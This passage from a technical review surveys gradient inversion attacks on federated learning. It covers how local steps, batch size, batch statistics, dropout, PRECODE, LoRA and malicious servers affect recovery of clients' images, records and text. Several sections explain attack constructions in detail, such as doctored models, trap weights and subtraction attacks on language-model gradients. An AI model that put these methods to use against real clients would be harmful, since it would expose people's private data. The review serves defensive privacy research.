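| Xia and colleagues | 2025 | 25.8 | 20.3 |
| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 2026 | 26.5 | 23.2 |

A PSNR of 15 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 18% of the full range, and 26.5 to about 5%. Xia and colleagues have since revised their attack and report 26.1 and 23.9, so it's unclear which of the two newest attacks is stronger at 250 steps. Their LPIPS scores, 0.119 and 0.211, are evidently on a different scale from Du and colleagues', whose threshold would count them as failures. Older attacks that plainly failed scored around 0.5 in Xia and colleagues' tests, while Du and colleagues' attack scored 0.12 on a batch of 100 from which it recovered nothing.

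More training steps can help an attacker. Xia and colleagues' reconstructions improved as the client took more steps, up to 25, and then got worse. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes attacks on vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA, in which each client trained on 16 images for two to eight steps. One attack that used an image generator kept improving as the number of steps grew.

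These results come from conditions that favour the attacker. Both multi-step studies attacked mainly small convolutional networks with random weights, used images about 30 pixels wide, and held the labels fixed at known or recovered values. The clients in Xia and colleagues' main tests had 50 images, so 250 steps meant 50 passes over the same pictures. The client in the earlier FedAvg example takes 240 steps on 600 examples, 12 times as much data. Reconstructions got worse as Xia and colleagues increased the client's data from 10 images to 200. Ghosh and Bhattacharya found that all the attacks they compared did worse when the client's images came from fewer classes, which is common in practice.

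Local steps still hinder some new attacks. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents an attack that isolates individual records in a census income dataset. More local computation lowered the attack's accuracy and produced false positives, because weight drift can look like the signal of a record that isn't there. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. Steps on many different examples probably protect more than repeated passes over a few.

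### Batch size and image content

Du and colleagues also varied how much data goes into one gradient, attacking a ResNet-18 under FedSGD with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32 to 512 pixels. The attacks worked on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and on batches of fewer than about 30, but worked poorly beyond those limits. Wang, Hugh and Li report a similar weakness in *More than Enough is Too Much* (2023), where the attack by Geiping and colleagues recovered only one image from a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images.

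Du and colleagues argue that the average LPIPS of a batch is an adequate measure, since images in the same batch tend to leak about equally. Their appendix gives a reason to doubt this. There they estimate how often the attack recovers the most exposed image in the batch, counting an image as recovered if its PSNR is above 18 and its LPIPS is below 0.1.

| Batch size | Average LPIPS | Images recovered | Chance of recovering the most exposed image |
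|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.065 | 35% | 99% |
| 15 | 0.079 | 15% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.093 | 4% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.117 | 0% | 0% |

At a batch size of 20, the attack recovered about one image in 25, but it recovered the most exposed image almost half the time. At a batch size of 100, the generator-based attack still recovered the most exposed image in about 9% of cases, although its average LPIPS of 0.132 would suggest complete safety.

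How well an attack reconstructs an image also depends on what the image shows. In reconstructions of clocks from ImageNet, the outline survived but the time was wrong, and numbers and text disappeared. Generators also did badly on kinds of picture they had not learned, such as cartoon guitars. Du and colleagues conclude that researchers often overestimate the risk. That conclusion is reasonable where the sensitive part is a small detail, but less reassuring where the outline itself is sensitive.

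Large batches also don't protect every kind of model. The exact attacks on linear layers and language models described earlier recover whole batches without this kind of search, and the attack on text also works on FedAvg updates. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews existing attacks, including ones that recover large batches and ones that accumulate leakage over many rounds. Accumulated leakage matters because a client that takes part repeatedly sends several updates computed from much the same data, whereas the experiments above attack one round at a time.

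### Early and late rounds

To test how the stage of training affects privacy risk, Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers from the VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked them throughout. The attacks posed a high risk in the early rounds and failed later. For VGG-11, the PSNR of the reconstructed images stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds, which means a typical pixel error of more than 30% of the pixel range.

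They explain this with a measure called input-gradient smoothness analysis (IGSA). It takes $K$ = 10,000 points $x_k$ very close to the client's image $x$ and measures how sharply the gradient changes there:

$$\mathrm{IGSA}(x) = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert J(x_k)\,\omega \big\rVert\right)^{-1}$$

$J(x_k)$ contains the derivatives of the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $\omega$ gives more weight to the layers near the input. A high score means the gradient changes gently as the picture changes, so a search has a smooth slope to follow. In the experiments, the score was high while the attacks worked, then dropped and fluctuated at low values when they failed.

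Like the probe Valadi and colleagues used, the measure describes how hard the search is, not how much information the gradient contains. If a gradient didn't depend on the image, $J$ would be zero and the smoothness would be infinite, yet the gradient would reveal nothing about the image.

Wang and colleagues found that many published attacks had made the early stage even easier to attack. The code for several of them drew the initial weights evenly between -0.5 and 0.5. By default, PyTorch, the software most of these researchers use, draws them from a range that shrinks as layers get wider, about -0.036 to 0.036 for a layer with 768 inputs. Wang and colleagues attacked a single CIFAR-10 image with the original 2019 method from three random starting points. With the wide weights, the method could recover the image from a lucky starting point. With PyTorch's default weights the result was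 very noisy, and with a pretrained model it was hardly recognisable.

That is good evidence that the early attacks don't represent ordinary practice. The difference may also explain conflicting results for ViT-B/16. It leaked almost nothing when Valadi and colleagues tested trained models (an SSIM of 0.017), but *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) reports an SSIM of 0.56 for a standard attack on the same architecture with random weights.

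But even if the attack stops working after round 15, clients who took part earlier are still exposed, because the server already holds every update from the first 15 rounds. The number of vulnerable rounds depends on how fast the model learns. In Du and colleagues' experiment, each client went through its data ten times per round, so a project with less local training would probably be vulnerable for more rounds. Starting from a pretrained model would avoid much of this early vulnerability, at least against the attacks Wang and colleagues tried.

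### Batch statistics

A pretrained model did not protect clients' data in an experiment from *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022). The experiment simulated nine clients, such as hospitals, training a ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 images, and the ninth had one. All nine trained with BatchNorm in training mode.

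This defeated the attack by Geiping and colleagues even for the client with one image. That attack assumes fixed statistics, so it calculates gradients with a slightly different model from the client's, and the true image no longer produces a matching gradient.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues fixed this by using the updated averages, which the clients sent along with their weights. Their attack updates its own copy of the averages in the same way as the client, and adds a penalty for each layer $l$:

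$$\sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x) - \bar\mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x) - \bar\sigma_l^2 \rVert$$

Here $\mu_l(\hat x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat x)$ are the mean and variance that the guess produces in layer $l$, and $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l^2$ are the client's. ResNet-18 has 4,800 BatchNorm channels, so the server gets 9,600 extra numbers. For a client with one image, these numbers describe that image alone. The search started from an average chest X-ray made from public data and recovered the patient's X-ray closely enough to identify it among all the images in the project.

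The other eight clients did not leak identifiable images. More images per batch and more local steps weakened the attack, since the running averages then mix several batches and the server can only estimate what happened at each step. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably exaggerated the risk for clients with realistic amounts of data. They also found that the attack fails if clients don't share their statistics, though each client then ends up with a slightly different model. Training in inference mode would leave no new statistics to send, but leakage was higher in that mode in the architecture experiments.

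Their results on how the stage of training affects leakage contradict those of Du and colleagues. Reconstructions were clearer in round 90 than in early rounds, and a model trained from scratch leaked less than a pretrained one. Their attack used the batch statistics and an average X-ray, while Du and colleagues' used only the gradient and a preference for smooth pictures. So how well late rounds protect clients seems to depend on what other information the attacker has. For clients with several images, however, the clearer reconstructions looked like convincing X-rays but were not real leaks, because they matched none in the training data.

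### Dropout

When a client trains with dropout, the server doesn't know which neurons were switched off, so it doesn't have the exact model that produced the gradient. Scheliga and colleagues showed that this stops standard attacks, then overcame the protection by searching for the pattern of switched-off neurons, called the mask, along with the image. Their attack starts from a random mask and a random image and adjusts both until the gradient they produce matches the client's. The mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 during the search, and a penalty keeps the share of inactive neurons near the known dropout rate.

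The table shows SSIM for single images. The MLP is a network of fully connected layers, and LeNet is a small convolutional network.

| Model and images | Dropout rate | Standard attack without dropout | Standard attack with dropout | Attack that also finds the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Small vision transformer, digits | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
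| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

For ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, the new attack did better with dropout than the standard attack did without it. Scheliga and colleagues got the same result when they gave a standard attack the client's masks. They suggest that a known mask makes the problem easier, because the switched-off neurons match automatically and leave fewer gradient values to fit.

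The attack weakens with larger batches because each image has its own dropout mask. For the small transformer on digits, there are 327,184 unknowns for one image, compared with 784 without dropout, and over five million for a batch of 16. At a dropout rate of 0.25, the SSIM fell from 0.96 for one image to 0.91 for 4, 0.86 for 8 and 0.66 for 16. At a rate of 0.5 and a batch of 16, it was 0.26. The MLP was much easier to attack, with an SSIM of 0.80 on digits even at a rate of 0.75 and a batch of 16.

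Heavy dropout could therefore give a client some protection, but it would reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 0.25 raised the small transformer's accuracy from 64% to 71%, but a rate of 0.75 lowered it to 45%. Scheliga and colleagues tested only one local step. They expect several steps to make the attack far more complex because each step uses new masks.

### Relying on ordinary training

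Based on their results, Du and colleagues recommend defences that use the inherent properties of federated learning, or lightweight additions, over complex designs. A project could, for example, increase the number of local steps or mix public samples into each client's data. It could also find the rounds and the parts of the model that leak most and protect only those. They recommend this partly because the noise needed to stop these attacks can severely reduce accuracy, and cryptography adds computation and communication.

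The case for relying on ordinary training is strongest for large clients. A hospital that trains on thousands of scans, takes hundreds of steps and keeps its batch statistics private is a hard target for every image attack described here. Wang and colleagues also think the threat in practice is limited, but they still add noise, without a privacy budget, to the gradients at the first local step and less often at later ones. This lowered accuracy by about 2 to 3% in their tests.

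All clients in a project follow the same training recipe, but it protects them unequally because clients with less data take fewer local steps. In one experiment by Du and colleagues, 99 clients had 500 images each and one had 10. Every client made one pass over its data in batches of 10, so the 99 clients took 50 steps each, while the other took a single step and in effect sent the server an exact gradient. Du and colleagues set this client up deliberately to give the attacks their best chance, but any large project will include phones with only a few photographs.

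Protection also varies from round to round. The same client may join in round 2, when the model is easy to attack, and again in round 400. The server samples the clients, so a client can't choose its rounds, and in most systems it can't tell how exposed it was.

A project could turn these conditions into rules by excluding clients with too little data and always starting from a pretrained model, but how much data is enough depends on the attack. A client with 50 images and 100 local steps would have seemed safe when tested with the 2020 attack, but not with the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Scheliga and colleagues conclude that architectural features such as dropout cannot be assumed to protect clients sufficiently, and recommend combining them with other defences. *Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a training method whose updates depend on earlier steps, which would hinder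 a simple attack, but it claims no inherent resistance to gradient inversion and leaves robust protection to differential privacy or cryptography.

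## Structural defences tested by attacks built against them

Most of the attacks described so far were general-purpose searches that researchers ran unchanged against different models. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. Dropout stopped a standard attack but not an adaptive one that also searched for the dropout mask. Researchers have now built attacks against several other structural defences, and most of those defences did worse than their first evaluations suggested.

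### Random sampling inside the model

PRECODE, short for "privacy enhancing module", is a small set of layers that can be added to almost any network, usually just before the final classification layer. The researchers who defeated dropout had proposed it in 2021 as a defence that costs almost no accuracy. It takes the features $z$ that the earlier layers extracted, computes a list of means $\mu$ and a list of spreads $s$, and draws a random vector from them. A decoder $D$ then turns that vector back into features for the classifier:

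$$b = \mu(z) + s(z) \odot \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \hat z = D(b)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\xi$ is a list of fresh random numbers, 256 of them in the standard version.

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, explain why the variational module stops a search that tries to match the client's gradient. The module draws new random numbers each time the attacker computes the gradient of a guess, so the same image gives a different gradient each time. The gradients of the decoder and the final layer are also almost ten times larger than the rest, so they dominate the distance that the search tries to reduce. The search therefore changes direction at each step and never converges.

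They then attacked their own defence by matching only the gradients of the layers before the module. The table shows the results for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The noise in the last three rows is normally distributed, with the standard deviation given.

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 59.9% | 1.00 |
| PRECODE | Standard | 59.8% | 0.01 |
| PRECODE | Ignores the random layers | 59.8% | 1.00 |
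| Noise of 0.01 on the whole gradient | Standard | 59.8% | 0.63 |
| Noise of 0.1 on the whole gradient | Standard | 55.7% | 0.04 |
| PRECODE, and noise of 0.01 on the layers before it | Ignores the random layers | 59.6% | 0.17 |

The adaptive attack recovered the images almost perfectly but needed about three times as many search steps as an attack on the undefended network.

*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) had already defeated PRECODE on a fully connected network without any search. It recovers the input by dividing the first layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. The random numbers near the end of the network change the first layer's error signals, but these signals appear in both gradients and cancel in the division. The reconstructions had a PSNR above 150, so they were exact up to rounding.

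Scheliga and colleagues reply that removing the biases from all fully connected layers prevents this calculation without harming the model. For a single image, though, removing them hides only the image's overall scale.

PRECODE did better in other architectures. Under the attack that ignores the random layers, the module lowered the SSIM of images recovered from ResNet-18 from 0.82 to 0.22 for digits and from 0.56 to 0.16 for CIFAR-10. A small vision transformer still leaked digits at 0.55. Scheliga and colleagues attribute the difference to convolutions, which reuse the same weights across overlapping parts of the image. As with any failed search, another attack might still recover the images. For example, a single image can be calculated directly from a vision transformer's patch and position gradients. That calculation uses only layers before the module, so the random numbers would cancel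 there too.

The last row of the table shows the first repair that Scheliga and colleagues proposed, which adds noise only to the gradients of the earlier layers because PRECODE already disrupts attacks on the later ones. This combination protected better than the same noise on the whole gradient, with almost the same accuracy. On digits, however, it left an SSIM of 0.47, above their limit of 0.4 for successful protection.

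Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2023) propose a different repair in *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks*. They move the random sampling close to the input, which leaves an attacker few unaffected gradients. The original module is too large to use there. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, the encoder needs 4,096 × 512 weights and the decoder 256 × 4,096, about 3.1 million in total, which is far more than many small image models contain. Its fully connected layers also discard information about where things are in the picture. The new version uses convolutions instead, and it prevented three existing search attacks in tests on three architectures and six image collections.

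Those tests did not cover two kinds of attack. Scheliga and colleagues excluded attacks that calculate the data directly because they considered a network without biases immune to them. An attacker could also treat the client's random numbers as unknowns and search for them together with the image, as the same researchers had done to defeat dropout.

### Modelling what a defence does to the gradient

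*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* describes a general way to design adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can work out how likely it is to turn a given image into the gradient that arrived, and can combine this with how plausible the image is to begin with:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\; \log p(g^* \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The usual search objective is a special case. Its squared Euclidean distance is the right choice if the defence adds normally distributed noise, and its penalty for rough images crudely approximates $p(x)$. For any other defence, the standard attack uses the wrong formula and is weaker than it could be.

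The framework's experiments tested a defence that sets a random half of the gradient to zero and adds noise. On CIFAR-10 images at the start of training, the best standard attack reached a PSNR of 18.7, and the attack with the correct formula reached 20.7. Tests using only standard attacks would have overestimated the defence's protection.

The same paper also defeated two published defences, using attacks that needed simple changes or none. Soteria alters the gradient of one chosen layer, so the attack leaves that layer out. An attacker who doesn't know which layer it is can try each in turn. Automatic Transformation Search distorts the training images with sequences of three to six edits chosen to make reconstruction hard. It worked late in training, but in the early rounds the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues recovered large parts of the images. The defence's original tests had used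 the same attack, but not in the early rounds.

### Mixing gradients through the loss and the labels

*Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy* (Eloul, Silavong and colleagues, 2024) suggests a defence that works without adding noise or layers. A client would either put examples with the same label into each batch or train with mean squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification. The paper reports no loss of accuracy on common benchmarks.

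The idea starts from a weakness of the final layer. With cross-entropy, the error signal of output $j$ is $p_j - y_j$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. An untrained model with 10 classes gives each of them a probability of about 0.1. If a batch contains two examples with different labels and features $a$ and $b$, the error signals for the first example's class are -0.9 and 0.1. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then gives

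$$\frac{-0.9\,a + 0.1\,b}{-0.9 + 0.1} = 1.125\,a - 0.125\,b$$

which is close to $a$. With the 5,749 people in a standard collection of face photographs as classes, the result is 1.0002 $a$ - 0.0002 $b$, so the mixture almost disappears.

If both examples have the same label, their error signals are both -0.9 and the division gives the average of $a$ and $b$. Mean squared error has a similar effect because its error signals depend on the model's raw outputs. These can be positive or negative and are about as large for wrong classes as for the correct one, so every example contributes substantially to every row.

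Eloul and colleagues found that the error of the direct calculation then became about as large as the data itself. They also ran three kinds of search attack from earlier work against a single linear layer and a small convolutional network. They scored the attacks by comparing edges in the original and reconstructed images, because mean squared error fluctuated widely on partly recovered digits. They found that the mixing also helped in convolutional networks, but its effect depended on network size.

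None of these attacks was designed to undo the mixing, which appears to be reversible because other rows of the same gradient contain different mixtures. Suppose the model gives some wrong class a probability of 0.11 for the first example and 0.09 for the second. The division for that class gives 0.55 $a$ + 0.45 $b$. Subtracting the average, multiplying by 10 and adding the average back gives $a$ exactly. The attacker doesn't know the two probabilities, but any guess at $a$ and $b$ determines them, so the attacker can search for a guess that fits all the rows. The search is delicate because the rows differ only slightly, but the defence does not obscure those differences.

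Mixing in the final layer also leaves the earlier layers unprotected. For example, the leak that Boenisch and colleagues measured in fully connected ReLU layers does not depend on the client's loss function or label grouping. Grouping examples by label also lets the server learn the label of the whole batch from the final layer.

### Low-rank adapters

A client that fine-tunes with LoRA sends only the gradients of two thin matrices, so it seems to reveal little. *DAGER*, the published attack on text, also fails on LoRA updates once the batch contains more tokens than the rank $r$ of those matrices. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) notes that $r$ is usually between 1 and 64, so even one long sentence can contain more than $r$ tokens.

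Their attack needs a malicious server. The server distributes a doctored pretrained model and doctored LoRA matrices, and each altered part has a job:

1. Position vectors: for each position in the sentence, the server puts very large values, 100 and -100, into two coordinates that belong to that position alone.
2. Attention: in all but the last block, the weights make each token attend only to itself, so the tokens pass through without mixing.
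3. LoRA matrices: each column of one matrix is set to respond to one target position.
4. Last block and classifier: these average the tokens and produce a large, predictable error signal.

The gradient of that column is then a weighted sum of all the token vectors $y^{(i)}$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_n} \;\propto\; \sum_i y^{(i)}_{u}\, y^{(i)}_{v}\; y^{(i)}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two coordinates of the target position. The target token's weight is 100 × (-100), or about -10,000. Ordinary word vectors have entries between roughly -1 and 1, so the other tokens have weights of at most about 1. The column is therefore almost a copy of one token's vector. The server subtracts the position vector it planted and looks up the word.

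A matrix of rank 4 exposes four tokens, one for each column. The server gets round this limit by targeting different positions in different blocks of the model, so four blocks expose a sentence of 16 tokens. The attack did as well at rank 2 with several blocks as at rank 16 with one. Lowering the rank therefore does not protect against a server that controls the model.

In a batch of several sentences, each column contains the average of the words at one position, and the attacker searches the vocabulary for words that fit this average. The table shows the share of tokens recovered from RoBERTa-base, an encoder, with a rank of 4 and 16 tokens per sentence, as a range over five text collections.

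| Sentences in the batch | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 8 | 98–99.8% |
| 16 | 86–91% |
| 32 | 60–66% |
| 64 | 42–52% |

The largest batch contains 1,024 tokens, 256 times the rank.

The doctored model gives nearly all the probability to one class whatever the input, so a client who checked its accuracy would notice. Sami and colleagues answer that phones usually train unattended at night and that the attack needs only one round. That is plausible for phones, but a hospital's data team would probably look at the training loss.

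The subtler attack in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* changes the architecture of a vision transformer but not its weights. LoRA normally freezes the position embedding, so the server doesn't receive the gradient that reveals the error signals of individual patches. Without that gradient, a search for the client's image can produce one whose gradient is close to the client's but whose patches are in the wrong places. The server therefore specifies a new trainable position embedding in every block after the first, and the gradient of each one reveals the error signals for its layer.

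The table shows the effect on an existing attack that uses an image generator. Each update is computed from one image, and the client model is a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

| Images | SSIM, normal LoRA model | SSIM, extra position embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Cars | 0.07 | 0.72 |

With four CIFAR-10 images per batch, the score still rose from 0.13 to 0.63. The gains were small with batches of 16 or 32, where each position gradient sums the error signals of many images. When clients took several local steps on 16 images, the score rose only from about 0.08 to between 0.22 and 0.24. Two attacks that search for pixels directly gained little from the change in any setting.

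The paper calls this server honest-but-curious because it follows the announced protocol and tells clients about the extra embeddings, which the paper reports also improve the model. Geiping and colleagues' definition of honest-but-curious excludes a server that changes the architecture to suit the attack, so by their standard this server is malicious. Clients would still find it hard to object, because the change looks like ordinary engineering.

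Both attacks show that a small update does not protect privacy when the server can control what the update contains. Neither shows that a normal LoRA update, computed on an unaltered model, reveals long texts or large batches.

### Text beyond the hidden dimension

For full fine-tuning, the corresponding limit is the hidden dimension. Beyond it, every token passes *DAGER*'s span test. Two attacks from 2026 recover text beyond this limit without altering the model.

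*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) assumes an honest-but-curious server that sees the gradient of one client's batch. It replaces the yes-or-no test with a ranking of tokens. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own slice of the weight matrix, and the attack scores every token by how well it fits the slices of the most informative heads. It then builds candidate sentences from a pool of high-scoring tokens, favouring sentences that fit the second layer's gradient and read like natural language.

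The last step uses much more of the gradient. The attacker computes the gradient $g_i$ that each candidate sentence would have produced, and looks for a few candidates whose gradients add up to the one the client sent:

$$g^* \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, g_i$$

The set $S$ can contain at most as many sentences as the batch. The attack picks the candidate whose gradient is closest in direction to $g^*$, fits the weights $\alpha_i$, subtracts the result from $g^*$, and picks the next candidate to match the remainder. Removing this step hurt the results more than removing any other.

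Li and Li tested it on GPT-J, a language model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, using film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. The scores measure overlap with the true text, and 100 is perfect.

| Reviews in the batch | *DAGER* | *SOMP* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

Sixteen reviews of this length can contain 8,192 tokens, twice the hidden dimension. *DAGER* already performed poorly on four reviews, which contain at most 2,048 tokens, so in practice its search failed well before the theoretical limit. The newer attack recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. It also worked after local training, recovering about 95% of the words in short texts with GPT-2 after a client had trained on its data 20 times.

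Shrikanth and colleagues assume a much weaker position for the attacker, who is simply another client. The server broadcasts the shared model before and after each round, and the difference, divided by the learning rate, is the average gradient of all $c$ clients. The attacker subtracts its own contribution:

$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

$R$ is the average gradient of everyone else. It may cover hundreds of sentences, and the attacker never sees an individual update.

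The attack works best on models with parallel-residual blocks, such as Pythia and GPT-J. In these blocks, attention and a fully connected part (the MLP) run side by side on the same input, instead of one after the other. The input to the first MLP at each position therefore depends only on the token there, and not on the rest of the sentence. The attacker already has the list of tokens from the embedding gradient, so it can compute the MLP's internal activations $a_v$ for every token $v$ on the list. The MLP's gradient is

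$$G_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_{v} d_v\, a_v^{\top}$$

where $d_v$ is the sum of the error signals at all positions where token $v$ occurs. Only the $d_v$ are unknown, and ordinary least squares finds them if the activations are linearly independent.

This is possible only if the number of distinct tokens is no larger than the width of the MLP, usually four times the hidden dimension. In the main test, 128 sentences contained 921 distinct tokens, more than Pythia-160M's hidden dimension of 768 but far below its MLP width of 3,072. The limit that stopped *DAGER* came from the matrix it used, and the adjacent matrix has a higher limit.

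The rest of the attack is a loop. A search builds candidate sentences from the listed tokens, guided by the gradient of the output table and by how natural the sentence sounds. The attacker then computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks it word by word against $R$. If the sentence really was in the training data, its contribution should appear at the same strength $\beta$ for every word. The attacker subtracts the gradients of all the sentences that pass,

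$$R_{\text{new}} = R - \sum_{x} \beta_x\, \nabla L(x)$$

and searches again in what remains, where the other sentences are now easier to find. In the main test, four clients contributed 32 film-review sentences each, of up to 16 tokens. The first pass found 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes raised the total to 100. None of the accepted sentences was wrong.

Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from sums containing up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. They also extracted names, a street address and telephone numbers without errors from a sum over 128 email texts.

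They report that earlier attacks, including *SOMP*, recovered no sentence exactly in any of their settings. This comparison is harsh because it counts a sentence missing only its last token as a failure. *DAGER* cannot recover that token in this kind of training, since the model never receives it as an input. They also had to rebuild *SOMP* from its description.

The attack becomes less reliable with larger sums and longer texts. With 512 sentences of eight tokens, about five times the hidden dimension, recovery fell to between 41% and 43%, and it approached zero for much larger sums. With texts of up to 48 tokens from 32 emails, the attack recovered everything, but at 96 tokens recovery dropped sharply and a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. Shrikanth and colleagues explain that a word used in many sentences has only one $d_v$, which merges all its contexts. The loop also stops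 if no sentence passes the check, because there is then nothing to subtract.

Models whose blocks run attention and the MLP one after the other are harder to attack, because the MLP's input depends on the whole sentence. A reduced version of the attack, used for these models, accepted 57 sentences over twelve experiments on GPT-2, 38 of them correct. It found none in a sum of 512. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32 film-review sentences.

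Recovery stayed the same across 20 FedAvg configurations with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. This agrees with the evidence that local steps give little protection when the weights change little between them.

### Which defences still stand

The hidden-dimension limit and PRECODE's resistance both came from how one attack method behaved, but people read them as limits on what the gradient contains. Later attacks recovered the data by using a different part of the gradient or by ignoring the part that had disrupted the earlier attack.

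Noise has held up best, though the experiments added it without calculating a privacy budget. In Shrikanth and colleagues' main test, every noise level tested reduced recovery from 100 sentences to none. With *SOMP*, the share of words recovered from a single short text fell from 78% at a noise level of 0.00001 to 27% at 0.0001 and 10% at 0.0005. For the vision transformers with extra position embeddings, noise of 0.1 reduced the SSIM to 0.03.

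Clipping alone barely weakened the attacks. The language-model attack still recovered 100 sentences, and the image attack still scored 0.77. This is expected because clipping a whole update to a fixed length does not change its direction.

These results still don't show how much noise is enough. Shrikanth and colleagues accept a sentence only if its gradients match to within about half a percent, so slight noise will make the check reject correct sentences. *DAGER* failed under slight noise for the same reason, and *TIGER* overcame this with a more tolerant test. Li and Li describe their noise tests as exploratory and leave testing against DP-SGD to future work. Added noise also counts as a structural defence until someone calculates its privacy budget.

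Several defences that add no noise also held up in these tests. Convolutional random sampling near the input resisted the attacks its developers tried, and gradient mixing resisted three older attacks. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning resists *DAGER* when the batch contains more tokens than the LoRA rank and the server does not modify the model. The subtraction attack still fails on very large sums of text gradients, particularly in models without parallel-residual blocks.

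Shrikanth and colleagues give a good example of how to report a failed attack. Their attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, a method that rescales the change to each weight before updating the model. In the first round, this rescaling leaves little more than the sign of each gradient entry, which destroys the proportions that their check relies on. They write that their current attack fails under that configuration, but that one designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

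## Servers that choose the model, and updates seen only as sums

A structural defence depends on the function that turns a client's data into an update. In the basic protocol, the server sends each client both the weights and the training program, so a malicious server can replace a function that resists attacks with one that leaks data. Attacks recovered little from ViT-B/16 with trained weights but much more with random ones, so the server can weaken the defence by sending random weights, without changing the architecture. DP-SGD's privacy proof, however, holds for any weights.

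### Models built to leak

The basic methods date from 2021 and 2022. Fowl and colleagues added a layer to the model. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, explain how it works. The server puts two linear layers near the input. All neurons in the first have the same weights, which measure one feature of the image, such as its brightness, and only their biases differ. Neuron $r$ switches on if the brightness exceeds a threshold $q_r$, and the thresholds rise in steps. The second layer treats all neurons alike, so an example sends the same error signal to every neuron it switches on. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from its neighbour's then leaves only the examples whose brightness lies between the two thresholds:

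$$\hat x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w_r - \partial L/\partial w_{r+1}}{\partial L/\partial b_r - \partial L/\partial b_{r+1}}$$

The earlier inputs (3, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 4), with error signals of 0.5 and -0.25, have brightness 6 and 8 if brightness is the sum of the values. A neuron with a threshold of 5 responds to both inputs, so its weight gradient is (1.5, -0.5, 0) and its bias gradient is 0.25. A neuron with a threshold of 7 responds only to the second input, so its gradients are (0, -1, -1) and -0.25. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's gives (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives exactly (3, 1, 2), the first input. If the server sets 128 equally likely brightness intervals, an image in a batch of 64 has about a 61% chance of being the only one in its interval.

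Boenisch and colleagues changed the weights of existing layers instead. Their "trap weights" make the neurons of the first linear layer activate so rarely that many respond to only one example in the batch. The server then recovers that example by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. In convolutional networks the linear layers come late, so the server also has to set the earlier filters to pass the image through almost unchanged.

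Wen and colleagues altered only the final classification layer. Setting most of its weights to zero magnifies one example's gradient so that it dominates the batch average. The server can then run an ordinary search as if the client had trained on that example alone.

*No More Guessing* (April 2026) extends the threshold method under a stricter threat model. The server may set the weights but not change the architecture, and it knows the range of possible input values but has no sample of similar data. Clients load the weights without checking them and send one gradient computed on all their data. The model is a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, a common choice for tables of records.

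The server gives all 1,000 neurons the same weights and different thresholds, and over several rounds it splits the intervals that contain records. Knowing when to stop splitting is difficult because a blend of two census records looks as plausible as a real one. The server therefore picks new random weights for the last layer each round, which changes the proportions in which records blend. If it can rebuild an interval's old blend from the gradients of the new, narrower intervals, each non-empty new interval almost certainly contains exactly one record.

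The attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's census records in 11 rounds, with no false records, so the very large batch gave this client no protection. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds even with an ideal stopping rule. However, the result depends on clients sending a single gradient, and the paper leaves defences such as added noise to future work.

### Whether clients would notice

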